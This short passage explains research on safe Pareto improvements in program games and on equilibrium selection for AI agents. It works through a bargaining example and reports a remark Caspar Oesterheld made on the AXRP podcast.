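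*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that can avoid some of this waste. Each has a default move and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with ones that are better for both players. If both defaults are 9 and both rules replace them with 5 and 5, each player gets $5 instead of nothing. If the rules give different replacements, the programs play their defaults, so the players still need to agree on what should replace incompatible moves, as they do in a commitment race.

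Caspar Oesterheld, who worked on several of these papers, told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that new ways to reach good equilibria often create more equilibria to choose from. Researchers who use game theory to describe people can leave open which equilibrium they will play, but someone building an AI system has to give it a way to choose.
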